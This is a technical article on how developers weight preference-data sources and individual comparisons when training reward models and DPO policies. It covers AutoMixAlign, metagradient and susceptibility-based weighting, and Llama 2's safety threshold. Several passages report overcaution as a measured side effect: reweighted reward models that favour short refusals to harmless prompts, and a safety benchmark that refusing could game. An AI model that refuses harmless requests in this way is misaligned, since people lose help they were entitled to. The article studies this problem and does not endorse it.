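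Success in pretraining may not carry over to preference data, because sources of ordinary text rarely conflict. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the model updates produced by different text sources during pretraining and found that they seldom opposed one another. DoReMi lowered the large model's loss on all 22 of its sources, including those whose share it had cut. No mixture can lower the loss on two sources at once if their labels favor opposite answers to the same prompt.

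Results from small reward models may also transfer poorly to large ones. In Tanwar and Atanasova's study, the smallest SmolLM2 model was much worse than the largest at preferring refusals when prompts were unsafe, though both were trained on the same mixture. A search that used the smallest model might add safety data that the largest doesn't need. It would also normally measure the reward models' accuracy, which is only weakly linked to how much a policy improves.

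A search also needs a target, and the target contains a judgement about values. Let s be the share of safety data. Suppose small runs show that accuracy falls short of its best by 10s² points on a helpfulness test and by 10(1 − s)² points on a safety test. If the developer gives the helpfulness test a weight of a and the safety test a weight of 1 − a, the total shortfall is

10as² + 10(1 − a)(1 − s)²

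which is smallest when s = 1 − a. A developer who counts the tests equally gets a 50/50 mixture, and one who counts helpfulness three times as heavily gets 75% helpfulness data. In this example the search simply returns the weights that the developer put in. Real curves are less tidy, but whenever the tests favour different mixtures, the answer depends on how much each test counts.

### How AutoMixAlign adjusts the weights

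Corrado and colleagues designed AutoMixAlign for preference data, and it needs no separate search for weights. It first trains a specialist model on each source with DPO and records the specialist's loss on every comparison in that source. It then trains one general model on all the sources, giving more weight to those where the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's by the most.

For a comparison z from source i, the lag is the clipped excess loss

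E(θ, z) = max{L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0}

where L is the DPO loss, θ is the general model and θᵢ is the specialist for source i. Writing Eᵢ(θ) for the average of E over source i, training aims for

min over θ, max over α, of α₁E₁(θ) + α₂E₂(θ) + … + αₖEₖ(θ)

where the weights α can't be negative and add up to 1. For any given model, the maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss. The general model therefore tries to make its worst shortfall as small as possible.

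Because of the clipping, a comparison has no effect on the general model once that model does as well on it as the specialist. Doing better than the specialist on one comparison therefore doesn't make up for doing worse on another. If a source has two comparisons with excess losses of +0.4 and −0.4, the plain average is zero, but the clipped average is 0.2, so the source still counts as lagging.

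In practice the weights move gradually. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each source's weight by exp(η × its excess loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose two sources start with weights of one half, their excess losses are 0.30 and 0.10, and η is 1. Multiplying gives 0.5e^0.30 = 0.675 and 0.5e^0.10 = 0.553, which rescale to 0.55 and 0.45. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach 0.88 and 0.12. Normally, though, the extra weight helps the general model improve on the source with the higher excess loss, so that excess loss shrinks.

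There are two versions of the algorithm, which differ in how they apply the weights:

- **Reweighting** draws equally from every source and multiplies each source's loss by its weight.
- **Resampling** uses the weights as sampling rates. It also divides each excess loss by the source's current weight before updating, to make up for the fact that it sees some sources less often. In the example, the first step then gives 0.60 and 0.40.

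Both versions blend the result with a small equal share for every source. With the settings Corrado and colleagues used, each source in a mix of two gets a weight of at least 5%.

They also prove that the resampling approach brings the worst source's loss close to the lowest achievable. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof uses ordinary losses instead of excess losses and covers only convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. Training a language model isn't a convex problem, so the evidence for using the method there comes from experiments.

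### Did it beat pooling and equal sampling?

Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions by imitation. Their first experiment combined Chatbot Arena votes, used for helpfulness, with CodeUltraFeedback, a coding dataset. The second combined UltraFeedback with safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. The third combined the Arena, coding and safety data.

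The table gives percentage scores on AlpacaEval 2 or MBPP (a programming test), and the average over all benchmarks in each experiment.

| Method | Arena + coding: MBPP | Average | UltraFeedback + safety: AlpacaEval 2 | Average | Arena + coding + safety: MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.9 | 36.1 | 8.6 | 31.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 |
| Pooling | 37.8 | 35.1 | 6.9 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
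| Equal sampling | 36.3 | 35.5 | 15.5 | 53.2 | 27.7 | 45.0 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 48.6 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 51.4 | 41.8 | 16.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 51.1 | 40.2 | 16.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 53.2 |

Neither default, pooling the data or sampling equally from each source, was reliable. With UltraFeedback and safety data, pooling scored only 6.9% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the safety specialist's 6.7%, which suggests that safety data dominated the pool. Equal sampling scored 15.5%. But when the mixture included Arena, coding and safety data, equal sampling cut the MBPP score to 27.7%, far below the starting model, while pooling left it at 50.0%. With only Arena and coding data, both defaults produced a lower average than no preference training.

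AutoMixAlign had the highest average in every experiment, but its lead varied a lot. The better of its two versions beat the better default by 6.3 points with Arena and coding data, 0.6 with UltraFeedback and safety data, and 3.4 with all three kinds. The paper's headline gain of 9.42 points compares AutoMixAlign with equal sampling, the worse default in the experiment with all three kinds.

Corrado and colleagues trained only one model for each method in each experiment, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Two of their additional runs used nearly identical procedures, drawing equally from each source and giving each the same weight. The two models scored 9.7% and 13.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and their averages differed by 0.6 points. The 0.6-point lead with UltraFeedback and safety data is therefore weak evidence, but a 6.3-point lead is harder to explain by chance.

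The safety results don't separate the methods well either. The only safety benchmark was ToxiGen, which measures how often a model's output is free of toxic language. With UltraFeedback and safety data, every method that trained on both scored above 99.7%. Among the methods that used all three kinds of data, reweighting scored lowest, at 95.9%, so it may have given up a little safety for its high helpfulness scores. A model could also do well on ToxiGen by refusing harmless requests, and the experiments didn't test for that.

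The averages also depend on which benchmarks go into them. The experiment with all three kinds of data used two helpfulness tests, two coding tests and one safety test. If helpfulness, coding and safety counted equally, reweighting's lead over pooling would shrink from 3.4 points to 2.2.

### Were better proportions responsible?

AutoMixAlign changes both the weights and the loss. Corrado and colleagues tested these changes separately with the Arena, coding and safety data. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for the reweighting version and the second is for the resampling version.

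| Source weights | Loss used to train the general model | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary | 27.7 | 45.0 |
| Equal | Clipped excess | 54.7, 52.2 | 52.6, 52.1 |
| Adaptive | Ordinary | 48.6, 48.6 | 52.6, 51.4 |
| Fixed at the average of an adaptive run | Clipped excess | 54.0, 45.3 | 54.1, 50.7 |
| Adaptive | Clipped excess | 54.3, 55.8 | 54.4, 53.2 |

Clipping alone, with the three sources still weighted equally, produced most of the gain over equal sampling. It also restored the coding score, which had dropped sharply under equal sampling, so the proportions were not the only problem. Overfitting to the coding data is a likely cause. Clipping limits it because the model stops learning from comparisons on which it already does as well as the specialist. When Corrado and colleagues removed clipping from the resampling version, the general model's loss on the coding data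 fell below the specialist's within half a pass, and they attribute the lower coding score to overfitting.

Adaptive weights alone also produced most of the gain, so the two changes seem to solve much the same problem. Clipping with adaptive weights scored one to two points higher than clipping with equal weights. That is a modest improvement for a method meant to find better weights, and it is uncertain because each setup was run only once.

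Corrado and colleagues conclude that weights need to adapt during training. Their resampling results support this, because fixing the weights at their average lowered the score from 53.2 to 50.7, slightly below pooling. But with reweighting, fixed weights did almost as well as adaptive ones (54.1 against 54.4). The two fixed-weight tests took their weights from the same source, yet their average scores differed by 3.4 points. How a developer applies the weights, or chance, may matter as much as whether the weights adapt.

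### What does it cost, and where does it apply?

AutoMixAlign takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, because the specialists together make as many passes over the data as the general model does, however many sources there are. A developer can train the specialists at the same time. This is much less training than the 14 DPO runs reported in *Tulu 3*, although those runs also tested which sources to include, which AutoMixAlign doesn't do.

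The experiments cover only DPO. Corrado and colleagues suggest trying the method on reward models, which would be a simple change because a reward model's loss has the same form, but nobody appears to have tested this yet. Reward models also carry an extra risk because they can overfit quickly, as InstructGPT's did. If a specialist has memorised its training data, the general model would be held to an unrealistic standard.

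### Worst-case training for groups of people

The sources can also be groups of people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) trains a policy to minimize its largest loss on any group. The method gives more weight to groups on which the policy has built up high losses, and scales the updates so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. It uses each group's ordinary loss, so it needs no specialists. It also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can learn a different answer for each group.

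Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-case training on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, they treated the most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. They then trained Gemma 2B, a model with two billion parameters, with a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. Over five runs, worst-case training improved loss and accuracy for the group the model served worst, and narrowed the differences between groups.

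In tests on synthetic data, the advantage was smaller when the groups differed only in size, because giving each group equal total weight already corrects for that. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They also warn that a worst-case rule may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances worst-case against average performance, but leave open how a developer should choose it.

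Using ordinary loss instead of excess loss makes a large difference when one group's labels are noisier than another's. The table uses the earlier example of a single pair of responses, A and B, with two sources and a model that can't tell which source a label came from. It shows the learned probability that people prefer A under three rules, assuming unlimited data and without the clipping.

| Labels favouring A in sources 1 and 2 | Equal shares | Smallest worst-case loss | Smallest worst-case excess loss |
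|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 60% | 76% |

When the sources disagree about which response is better, minimising the worst ordinary loss leaves the model at 50%, however lopsided either source is. At any other probability, one source has a loss above 0.69, the loss at 50%. When both sources prefer A, minimising the worst loss puts all the weight on the source with the more evenly divided labels. If source 2 were a copy of source 1 with 37.5% of its labels reversed by mistake, the model would learn only from source 2.

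Excess loss avoids this by subtracting the loss that even a specialist can't remove. In both rows it gives the sources nearly equal weight, with source 1 counting for 52% and 54%. Adding the group's identity to the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do, also removes the conflict if the model has enough capacity. But then the policy must be given each user's group, or a developer must still decide which group's answer to give users whose group is unknown.

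### Difficulty is not importance

The main objection to these methods is that they replace an obvious value judgement with a hidden one. AutoMixAlign's rule that no source should lag its specialist by more than necessary does not depend on how many people a source represents or how much harm its errors could do. In the 90% and 20% example, the model favours A slightly whether source 1 contains a thousand labels or a million. An excess loss of 0.1 counts the same on jokes as on suicide prevention.

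A source can lag for reasons unrelated to its importance. *DomainPilot* (2026) notes that a high loss on an example may reflect new material, noise, a difficult subject or a very short text. Excess loss should correct for noise. If a source's labels are random, neither the specialist nor the general model can get its loss below 0.69, so the source gets no extra weight.

That protection fails if the specialist memorises the noise, because AutoMixAlign measures each specialist's loss on the same comparisons it trained on, after up to three passes. Suppose memorisation lowers the specialist's loss on random labels to 0.50. The general model's loss of 0.69 then counts as a lag of 0.19. If the general model lags by only 0.10 on a clean source, the algorithm shifts weight from the clean source to the random one. Measuring the specialists on held-out comparisons would reduce this problem, but the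 algorithm would then need another standard for judging the general model's loss on its training comparisons.

Excess loss doesn't help when a source's labels are consistent but undesirable. If labellers reliably reward length, the specialist learns the habit easily, and the algorithm pushes the general model to match it. The algorithm treats every source on the developer's list as worth matching, which isn't a safe assumption. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, trained a reward model on almost all the popular public preference datasets combined. It averaged 68.9, while a model trained on just one of those datasets averaged 69.4. The half-point difference may be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the other datasets were all worth matching. The team's own curated data did better in the same test than the combination or any single dataset.

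How a developer divides data into sources also affects the weights. Listing the same dataset twice changes the mix under equal sampling, but it doesn't change AutoMixAlign's objective, because the largest excess loss stays the same. Splitting a dataset into different parts, however, can change the weights a lot. Suppose a safety source has an average excess loss of 0.10, but the 5% of its comparisons that concern self-harm have an excess loss of 0.48. If a helpfulness source has an excess loss of 0.30, the self-harm comparisons get little weight as part of the safety source, though they would get the most weight if they were a separate source. Corrado and colleagues say they divided their data by intuition, and Xu and colleagues note that a better optimiser can't recover distinctions that the division has erased.

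The objection is much weaker when the sources teach separate skills, because a large enough model may then bring every excess loss close to zero, and the weights mainly affect how quickly it gets there. Giving more weight to whichever skill lags is a sensible use of training time, and it keeps a large source from drowning out a small one. When sources give conflicting labels for the same prompts, the excess losses can't all reach zero. In the 90% and 20% example, the rule can at best leave the model's loss 0.28 above the specialist's on each source, and whether that is a fair compromise is a question about values.

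A developer could make the judgement explicit by multiplying each source's excess loss by an importance factor, or by allowing some sources a larger shortfall than others, but someone would still have to choose those numbers. The developer could instead use a small set of trusted comparisons to set the weights. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights individual comparisons this way, so the good and bad labels in a source don't have to get the same weight.

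## Can each comparison be given its own weight?

If every comparison has its own loss weight, training minimises

w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on comparison i. A source's share is then the total weight of its comparisons as a fraction of the whole. Nobody could choose 100,000 weights by hand, but in autumn 2026 two groups of researchers published ways to compute them for reward models. Both groups first decide how the finished model should perform on some test, then work backwards to the weights.

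### Learning weights from trusted comparisons

Hedi Driss, Evan Frick and colleagues describe one method for weighting each comparison in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They work at Hiddenweights, a company that aims to automate the preparation of AI training data, and at Arena, which runs the chatbot comparison site whose votes they used. Several also hold university posts.

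Their method needs a target set, a small collection of comparisons that the developer trusts. For each training comparison, it estimates whether a slightly higher weight would have lowered the trained model's loss on the target set. It does this by differentiating through the training process to compute the metagradient, the derivative of the target loss with respect to the weights.

Suppose that before a single training step, a model scores responses A and B equally, and 80% of the target set's labels favour A. The slope of the target loss with respect to the score gap is σ(0) − 0.8 = −0.3, so the loss falls as A's score rises relative to B's. With step size ε, a training comparison that favours A raises the gap by 0.5ε times its weight, and one that favours B lowers it by the same amount. The metagradient is therefore −0.15ε for the first comparison and +0.15ε for the second. The method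 raises the weight of the comparison that favours A and lowers the weight of the other, even if both came from the same source.

Real training has thousands of steps, and each one changes the effect of those that follow. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to compute metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters. It also explains how to modify training so that small changes to the weights have predictable effects.

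Driss and colleagues use two nested loops:

1. The inner loop trains a reward model in the usual way with the current weights, which all start at 1.
2. The outer loop computes the metagradient and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the target loss. Any weight that would become negative is set to zero.

Driss and colleagues usually split each training run into ten segments and update the comparison weights after each one, because updating only once per run would be slow. The next segment continues from the partly trained model. At the end of the run, the model returns to its starting point, but the comparison weights carry over to the next run. Very short segments don't work well. The researchers found that looking only one training step ahead, as some earlier methods did, made the results much worse.

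Separate weights can't cover comparisons that arrive later, so they also learned a rule that computes a weight from the text. An existing language model converts the prompt and the two responses into 1,536 numbers each. If φ is the combined list of 4,608 numbers, the weight is

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

The outer loop learns the constant b and the coefficients a, one for each number. The formula always gives a positive weight. In tests with 45,000 to 47,000 comparisons, it did about as well as giving each comparison its own weight.

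### What did the learned weights improve?

In the main test, Driss and colleagues trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 Arena votes. Their target set had 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or checked automatically. They tested the model on another 6,796. Learned weights lowered the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557.

Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than chance by this measure. The typical probability it gave to the correct label (the geometric mean) was about 52%, compared with 57% for the weighted model. The weighted model improved greatly on a poor baseline but was still far from reliable.

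All the training data in this test came from one site, so changing the shares of sources could not have produced the gain. Discarding comparisons helped less than weighting them in a similar test, where the best method that kept only the comparisons that looked most useful reached a loss of 0.619, against 0.578 for learned weights.

Discarding too many comparisons can also create a new bias. When one method kept only its top 10% of comparisons, the shorter response won in 81% of them, up from 40% in the full data, and the test loss rose to 1.74. Driss and colleagues think the model may have learned to rely on length.

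They also tested mixtures of human and machine labels. They asked the language model Gemini 3 Flash to judge the Arena responses, and it agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. They then combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 Gemini labels, using Arena votes on expert-level prompts as the target set. Adding the Gemini labels without weights gave worse results than using the human votes alone, but the combination with learned weights gave the best results.

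Another experiment added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These votes did the most harm when there were few genuine votes. Learned weights repaired the damage in almost every case, and the flagged votes' weights drifted downwards during training.

It's less clear that these two results required individual weights. A developer who knows which votes came from bots can drop them, and a smaller share of Gemini labels might also have beaten human votes alone. Driss and colleagues didn't compare their method with the best source-level mixture.

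### Why can a small target set be enough?

A developer with some trusted comparisons could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues compared three uses of the same science and coding comparisons: adding them all to the training data, using them all as the target set, and using 250 as the target set while training on the rest. The last option gave the lowest test loss at every budget they tried.

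Training a reward model from scratch takes many examples, but choosing how to weight a larger dataset may take far fewer. Driss and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model. In their example, half the labels in a large source have a small systematic error. Training on the whole source and then on a few clean examples leaves an error that more source data never removes. If the model is instead trained on the subset of the source that gives the best results on the clean examples, the error shrinks to zero as the source grows. The proof assumes a perfect search over possible subsets, which real training can't perform.

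### Measuring sensitivity to the mixture

Wang and colleagues at Resolution, an AI safety research nonprofit, first measure how each comparison affects the reward model, then compute the weights for all comparisons at once.

Let q be the current mixture and q′ another set of comparisons, such as a single source. Replacing a fraction h of the mixture gives

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Now choose something to measure, φ, such as the loss on a benchmark. Its susceptibility is the rate at which its average value changes as h rises from zero:

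χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

The angle brackets mean an average over models close to the trained one, n is the number of comparisons, and β is a constant that controls how closely those models must fit the data.

This precisely defines how sensitive a reward model is to its mixture. That sensitivity depends on which source grows, which behaviour the developer measures, and the starting mixture. Increasing the share of safety data might change a model's refusals a lot but its judgements of mathematics hardly at all. For the large models in the 2022 sweep, a developer who measured the slope at a 50% share would learn little about the much steeper slope near zero.

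The obvious way to measure a slope is to train several models on slightly different mixtures. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a result from statistical physics, which turns the slope into a covariance:

χ = −Cov[φ, L_q′ − L_q]

Here L_q′ and L_q are a model's losses on the new comparisons and on the current mixture. To estimate the covariance, the researchers start from the trained reward model and continue training it with added noise, which produces many slightly different models that still fit the data. They record each model's losses on the benchmark and on the training comparisons, then calculate how the losses vary together.

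Suppose two of these nearby models are equally likely and have the same loss on the current mixture. The first has a loss of 0.4 on a particular comparison and 0.5 on the benchmark, and the second has losses of 0.6 and 0.7. The covariance between the two losses is 0.01, so χ is −0.01. Giving the comparison more weight makes the first model more likely, because it fits the comparison better. The first model also does better on the benchmark, so the average benchmark loss should fall.

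A source's susceptibility is the average of its comparisons' susceptibilities. A developer who measures each comparison's susceptibility once can therefore predict the effect of a small change in any source's share, even if they decide later how to divide the data into sources.

### From measurements to weights

In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet propose running this calculation in reverse. The developer specifies a change in behaviour and solves for the change in the data that should produce it. Their first tests used small models and artificial tasks. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2 and trained on 74,508 comparisons from the first Skywork dataset.

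The researchers measured the loss on three parts of RM-Bench. The more elaborate style belongs to the better response in the easy part, to neither response in the normal part, and to the worse response in the hard part. They set a target of (2, −1, −2), meaning that the easy loss should rise while the other two fall. The easy loss has to rise because the model was getting many of those comparisons right by favoring the more elaborate style.

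The weight of comparison j is

wⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ

where dμ is the target, χ is now a table of every comparison's effect on each of the three losses, and α sets the strength of the change. The symbol χ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest change in the weights that should produce the target. Comparisons that push the losses in the desired direction gain weight, and those that push the other way lose it.

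About 5% of the weights came out negative. For these, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses and made the weight positive. This isn't equivalent to using a negative weight. If the model already scores the originally preferred response 2 points higher, the swap pushes that gap down about seven times as hard as the negative weight would.

The table shows accuracy after retraining, averaged over five runs. The last column covers the easy part of RM-Bench's set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the reward model should score a full answer above a short refusal.

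| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Harmless prompts, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4 | 96.3% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0 | 52.2% |
| Same, with 2,112 weights reset to 1 | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 76.0 | 83.0% |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1 | 94.6% |

The three-part target raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by 14.2 points and lowered it on the easy part by 14.0. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. The effect also varied by subject, with accuracy on hard comparisons rising from 30% to 66% in chat but staying at 29% in coding.

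The weights did more than penalise length. With weights based only on the difference in length, accuracy fell to 46% on the easy part and rose to 72% on the hard part, which suggests that the model had started to prefer short responses. Its RewardBench 2 score also fell by more than nine points. The researchers didn't tune the strength of this simpler method, so a milder version might have done better.

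### Tracing a side effect to its source

The three-part target made the model much worse at judging responses to harmless prompts. On the easy part, the model preferred the full answer to the short refusal only 52% of the time, down from 96%.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 2,112 training comparisons, under 3% of the data, in which a long answer beat a short refusal. These comparisons train a reward model to score unnecessary refusals lower, but also to score longer answers higher. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, about two-thirds of the damage disappeared and the gain on the hard part remained.

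A more detailed target also prevented the damage. It set separate goals for the easy, normal and hard parts of five subjects, including harmless prompts. But the gain on the hard part was smaller, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

### What a single share per source leaves out

Nearly all of the 2,112 comparisons came from WildGuard, a safety dataset that includes both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. The preferred response to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, while the preferred response to a harmless one is an answer. Under the three-part target, comparisons with harmful prompts had an average weight of 0.96, and those with harmless prompts averaged 0.43. WildGuard's overall average of 0.64 describes neither group well.

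A developer who cut WildGuard's share to 64% of its original size would weaken both lessons equally. The developer would have to treat the two groups differently to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests without making it less cautious about dangerous ones.

Weights also varied within the other sources. Average weights for the seven sources in the Skywork data ranged from 0.64 to 1.10, while the standard deviation across individual comparisons was 0.56. Based on these figures, differences between the sources' averages account for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. Errors in the individual estimates probably make this percentage too low, and sources might matter more for a goal other than reducing style bias. Still, a developer who could adjust only the seven sources' shares of the data would miss most of the method's changes to the weights.

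Source averages can still be informative. OffsetBias, which contains answers that look good but have errors, had a negative susceptibility for loss on hard chat comparisons and a positive one on easy chat comparisons, so a larger share of it should reduce style bias. Magpie Ultra, a synthetic source, lowered the loss on both, but the method reduced its weight because it helped more on the easy ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test how much style bias a developer could remove by changing only these shares.

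*SAFER* offers further evidence that individual comparisons matter. Altering a small, carefully chosen fraction of them changed reward models' safety scores considerably but had little effect on their chat scores.

### Do the weights work on other models?

Both methods take a lot of computation, so it would help if developers could compute weights once and reuse them. Driss and colleagues learned weights on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them to train Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The weighted models beat the unweighted ones at every size. The rule for computing weights from text also worked on a dataset about three times as large, most of which had not been used to learn the rule.

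The training data in these tests included 5,000 science and coding comparisons similar to the target set. Some of the benefit may have come from giving those comparisons more weight as a group, which a developer could do by raising their source's share of the training mix.

Wang and colleagues used the comparison weights from their nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to train other models. Accuracy on the hard part rose by 16.0 points for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one. It rose by only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which started with a similar style bias and so had plenty of room to improve. The best weights seem to depend partly on the base model, at least for this method.

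Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new target required another training run. Those GPU-hours would be enough to train about 30 reward models of similar size, based on Malik and colleagues' figures, though the two teams may have used different chips. A developer with a few data sources could test many mixtures with the same amount of compute.

Other ways of reducing style bias may take less compute or work better. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining it. Its best gains on the hard part were between 10 and 13 points, on different reward models. A Llama-based model trained on the much larger second Skywork dataset got 86.5% of the hard comparisons right, compared with 56.6% here.

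### Can the weights overfit their target?

Any method that adjusts thousands of weights to improve results on one dataset can overfit to it. Driss and colleagues saw this when they fitted 155,577 weights to a target set of 3,000 expert-level votes. The first few updates improved results on separate test comparisons, but later updates improved results only on the target set. They used another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop, which is a small sample for that decision.

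Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success. RewardBench 2 was a more independent check, but they also looked at its scores when choosing the target and the strength of the change. Under the fifteen-part target, overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points while the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. One would expect this if the weights had partly adapted to RM-Bench itself.

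The theory behind their method also covers only small changes to the data, but the researchers made large ones. They acknowledge this and treat the method's success with large changes as an experimental finding.

Neither team trained a policy with its improved reward model. This is a serious gap, because large gains on reward-model benchmarks have sometimes made almost no difference to the final policy. A policy trained with the first reweighted Gemma model might write less padded answers, but it might also learn to answer harmless questions with short refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the policy's behaviour directly and using that as the target.

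*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes how to learn a weight for each comparison within DPO, so the weights affect the policy itself.

### The target set carries the value choice

With these methods, the developer no longer has to decide how much each source should count. Someone still has to choose the target, as in a search over source weights, but here that choice can override the preferences in the training data.

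Suppose a fraction q of the training labels on a pair favour A. If labels for A have weight g⁺ and labels for B have weight g⁻, the learned score gap is

log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g⁺/g⁻)

The first term comes from the labellers and the second from the weights. If 90% of labellers favour A but 80% of the target set's labels favour B, giving each label for B 36 times the weight of a label for A lets the model match the target set. As long as some labels favour each response, the right weights can produce any gap.

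*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* includes a proof that, under ideal conditions, learned weights can exactly cancel the effect of wrong labels. The same calculation would work just as well to cancel the effect of labels that reflect honest disagreement.

This matters little for a target set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, but it matters more for the expert-level target set, which comes from a group that makes up about 5.5% of Arena's votes. If voters with everyday requests have different tastes, weights fitted to that target will reduce their influence. Driss and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model became worse for those voters.

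The target used to choose the weights doesn't have to be a set of labelled comparisons. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's voters did. Over nine tests on chatbots left out of the fitting, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. A developer who used this target would adopt the voters' tastes, including their strong dislike of refusals.

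Setting the target also involves choosing proportions. Wang and colleagues' fifteen-part target gave coding a strength of 2.0, chat 1.5, and mathematics and the two kinds of safety prompt 1.0 each. The simpler target had no separate goal for harmless prompts, so nothing in the method protected performance on them, and the resulting damage shows how much such choices can matter.

Both groups' organisations describe this division of labour. Hiddenweights wants people to move from designing how models learn to "deciding what models learn". Resolution says the theory behind susceptibilities might identify the "knobs" that control a model's behaviour, but not how to set them.

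Moving the choice into a target set lets people inspect it. A team could read 250 comparisons in a day, argue about the labels and ask outsiders to check them. Nobody can do that with millions of comparisons, and people can't learn much about what the data reward from a figure such as "15% safety data".

But a set that small will leave out many subjects. If it contains nothing about medical advice, for example, the weights of medical comparisons will depend on how they affect the subjects the set does cover. Under Wang and colleagues' method, comparisons with no measurable effect on the target keep a weight of 1, so the original mixture still determines what the reward model learns from them.

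## Does keeping sources apart remove the choice of proportions?

Every method discussed so far trains a model on pooled comparisons, so a developer or an algorithm has to decide how much each source counts. A developer could instead give each source its own model or its own score. But a policy can write only one response at a time, so the separate judgements still have to be combined.

### Llama 2's two reward models

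Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, on the mixtures described earlier. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that a single model would have to both pick the better response and tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, which might confuse it. On Meta's own test sets, the helpfulness model was 7.0 points more accurate than the safety model on helpfulness comparisons, but the safety model was only 1.7 points more accurate on safety comparisons. The helpfulness model's mixture included safety data, which may be why the gap on safety was so small. Meta didn't report results for a single model built for both jobs, so its results don't show that two were necessary.

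Reinforcement learning needs one reward, so Meta had to combine the two scores, which both lie between 0 and 1. If s is the safety score and h the helpfulness score, the reward for response y to prompt x is

- s(x, y), if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses, or if s(x, y) is below 0.15
- h(x, y), otherwise.

Meta then converted the result to log-odds and standardised it, which doesn't change the ranking.

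The threshold of 0.15 affects the balance between safety and helpfulness, as the proportions of a pooled mixture would. Suppose a prompt has no tag, and the policy can write a full answer (safety 0.20, helpfulness 0.80) or a refusal (safety 0.90, helpfulness 0.30). With the threshold at 0.15, both responses get their helpfulness scores, and the answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.30. With the threshold at 0.25, the answer gets its safety score instead, and the refusal scores higher, 0.30 to 0.20. Raising the share of safety data in a pooled mixture could produce the same reversal.

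On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. A higher threshold would catch more of them but also penalise more of the safe responses. Touvron and colleagues don't report how other thresholds would have changed the chatbot.

The rule can also compare one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score. If the refusal's helpfulness score were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the risky answer would still rank higher even with the higher threshold. The effect of the threshold therefore depends on how the two models' scales compare.

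Data proportions still matter within each model. On tagged prompts, the safety model alone sets the reward, so helpfulness affects the reward only through what that model learned from the helpfulness data that makes up 10% of its mixture.

### ArmoRM weights 19 scores by prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness, code style and safety. The ratings come from eight datasets. Similar ratings from different judges stay separate, so the model has one helpfulness score based on ratings by HelpSteer's human annotators and another based on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

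The researchers froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters and fitted a new last layer by linear regression. Each kind of rating has its own coefficients in that layer, so fitting one doesn't affect the others, and UltraFeedback's 240,000 items can't outweigh the 30,000 safety labels from the BeaverTails dataset. The proportions of the datasets hardly matter at this stage, although the mixture that trained the frozen model still shapes the features the new layer uses.

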